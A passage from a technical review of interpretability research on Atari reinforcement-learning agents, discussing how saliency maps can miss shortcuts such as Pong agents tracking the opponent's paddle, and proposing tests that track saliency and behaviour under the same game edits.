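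Some of the score drops are caused by changes in reward rather than failures of perception. Kangaroo's official goal is to reach the joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points. Without monkeys, an agent that has learned to fight has nothing to do. Even PPO agents that trained without monkeys or coconuts scored 0, so a score of 0 there shows that an agent never learned to reach the joey, not that it misunderstood the screen. The Seaquest result is similar, because shooting enemies no longer earns anything.

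The colour changes are easier to interpret because they leave the rules alone. In Breakout, turning every brick red left PPO's score about the same (391 and 413), while turning the paddle and ball red reduced it to almost zero. The agent evidently depended on the usual colour of the paddle, the ball or both.

PPO showed a similar contrast in Amidar. Its score fell from 1,052 to 271 when the player looked like a paint roller, but rose to 1,313 when the enemies looked like pigs. This fits the suspicion from the Toybox experiments that some agents memorise enemy paths instead of watching the enemies, and Atrey and colleagues' observation that the player is almost always salient. But i-DQN's score fell more with the pigs (from 666 to 70) than with the paint roller (to 529), so the pattern depends on the agent.

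### The right objects and the wrong strategy in Pong

The Pong result is the most directly relevant to saliency maps. Maps of PPO agents highlight the ball and both paddles, the three things a person would watch. But according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, the agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height.

This works because the built-in opponent simply moves its paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. The opponent's paddle is therefore usually near the height of the ball, and an agent that copies the paddle's height will usually be in the right place.

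The finding comes from *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). Its agents, called SCoBots, first turn the screen into quantities a person can read, such as the distance between two objects, then use those to choose their actions. The researchers extracted a decision tree from a Pong agent and found that it relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles. They suggest that the opponent's paddle was a more reliable guide than the ball because the ball flickers.

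They then tested ordinary deep networks trained with PPO and DQN. These agents also did much worse when the opponent changed its behaviour, even though their saliency maps had highlighted all three objects.

A made-up example shows how the map and the strategy can come apart. Let $b$, $e$ and $p$ be the heights of the ball, the opponent's paddle and the agent's own paddle, in pixels from the top of the screen. Suppose the agent moves down when $z$ is positive and up when it is negative, where

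$$z = 0.8(e - p) + 0.2(b - p)$$

In ordinary play, $e$ is close to $b$, so the agent's paddle settles near the ball. Suppose the opponent stands still at 50 while the ball moves to 100. The agent's paddle stops where $z = 0$, at $0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 100 = 60$, and misses the ball by 40 pixels.

Moving the ball by one pixel changes $z$ by 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the opponent's paddle and 1.0 for the agent's own paddle. An accurate map should highlight all three because they all affect $z$. An agent that gave the opponent's paddle a weight of 0.1 and the ball 0.9, instead of 0.8 and 0.2, would stop at 95, which is close enough to hit the ball if its paddle is tall enough. Its map would highlight the same objects in different proportions.

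The map in this example correctly marks the opponent's paddle, which is the clue to the shortcut. But a good player also has a reason to watch the opponent, which is to aim the ball where the opponent can't reach it. Delfosse and colleagues describe observers who see the highlighted paddle and wrongly assume that the agent understands it has to get the ball past the opponent.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* argues that altering the game is the only way to expose such a shortcut explicitly. This claim is too broad, because the decision tree had already exposed a shortcut in a SCoBots agent. It is more plausible for an ordinary network, which has no tree to read.

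The results from the altered game aren't conclusive either. An opponent that stands still as the ball flies away creates scenes the agent never saw in training, and unfamiliarity alone could hurt its play. But PPO agents trained against this opponent averaged 18.1, so the network can learn the altered game. Delfosse and colleagues also report that agents fail to catch the ball when the opponent is hidden.

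Other agents relied on the opponent less. IMPALA still won the altered game, and PPO agents trained on images with the background masked out scored 12 with each of two kinds of mask. So not all Pong agents follow the opponent, but it is hard to say why they differ because the 2025 paper gives conflicting accounts of PPO's network. The main text says that every agent except IMPALA used the original DQN network, whereas the appendix says that PPO used an IMPALA-style one. If the appendix is right, the type of network is unlikely to explain why IMPALA coped so much better.

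The score shows only that the agent missed the ball more often. Recording the height of its paddle would test the explanation directly, because an agent that follows the opponent should stop its paddle near the height of the opponent's paddle when the two cues differ.

### Measuring saliency and behaviour under the same edit

The 2025 tests extend the Toybox results to many more games and algorithms, measuring the agents' behaviour. They also weaken the explanation that earlier agents failed because they had memorised a fixed list of moves. In these tests, ALE repeated the agent's previous action instead of its new choice a quarter of the time, so an agent couldn't succeed just by replaying such a list. Many agents still failed after small changes to the games.

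However, the case against the maps combines maps from ordinary Pong with scores from altered Pong. The tables compare only scores, so they can't show whether the maps would have changed along with the agents' play. Atrey and colleagues measured both saliency and play when they tested the displayed score in Amidar.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent study. It partly responds to Atrey and colleagues' finding that few claims based on saliency maps come with a test. It compares A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN agents in four Atari games using layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

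They then added up the relevance of the pixels in each object. For object $j$, the score is

$$h(o_j) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\,R_j^{(k)}(x)$$

$X$ is a set of 50 frames, and $S$ is the set of neurons in the last hidden layer that account for at least 90% of the output's relevance. $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, and $R_j^{(k)}$ is the part of that neuron's relevance that falls on the object. In a made-up example with one frame, two neurons have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, and the ball receives 0.5 from the first and 0.1 from the second, so its score is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.34$.

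The frames contain no overlapping objects, which avoids the problem Atrey and colleagues' boxes had when an enemy came close to the player. The frames also stay the same throughout training, so a change in the scores reflects a change in the network, not in the scene.

Beylier and colleagues accept that these scores can't establish whether an agent uses an object, so they added tests of behaviour. In Breakout, they changed the colours of the bricks, the displayed score and the wall above, and measured how well the agents performed. They report that differences in saliency between algorithms correspond to differences in behaviour.

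This improves on explaining an agent from a few selected frames. It tests whether agents with different saliency profiles differ in robustness. The fixed frames are good for comparing agents, but unsuited to testing whether one agent's saliency map and play change together after an edit. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tracked both saliency and behaviour through the same edits to the game state.

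Pong would be a good place to try it, since the edit already exists and the rival explanations lead to different predictions. Researchers could pause the game, move only the ball, then move only the opponent's paddle, and record the agent's logits and a new saliency map each time. If the agent follows the opponent, its preferred move should change mainly with the opponent's paddle. The made-up agent above would have the same gradient map in every case, even when it misses the ball.
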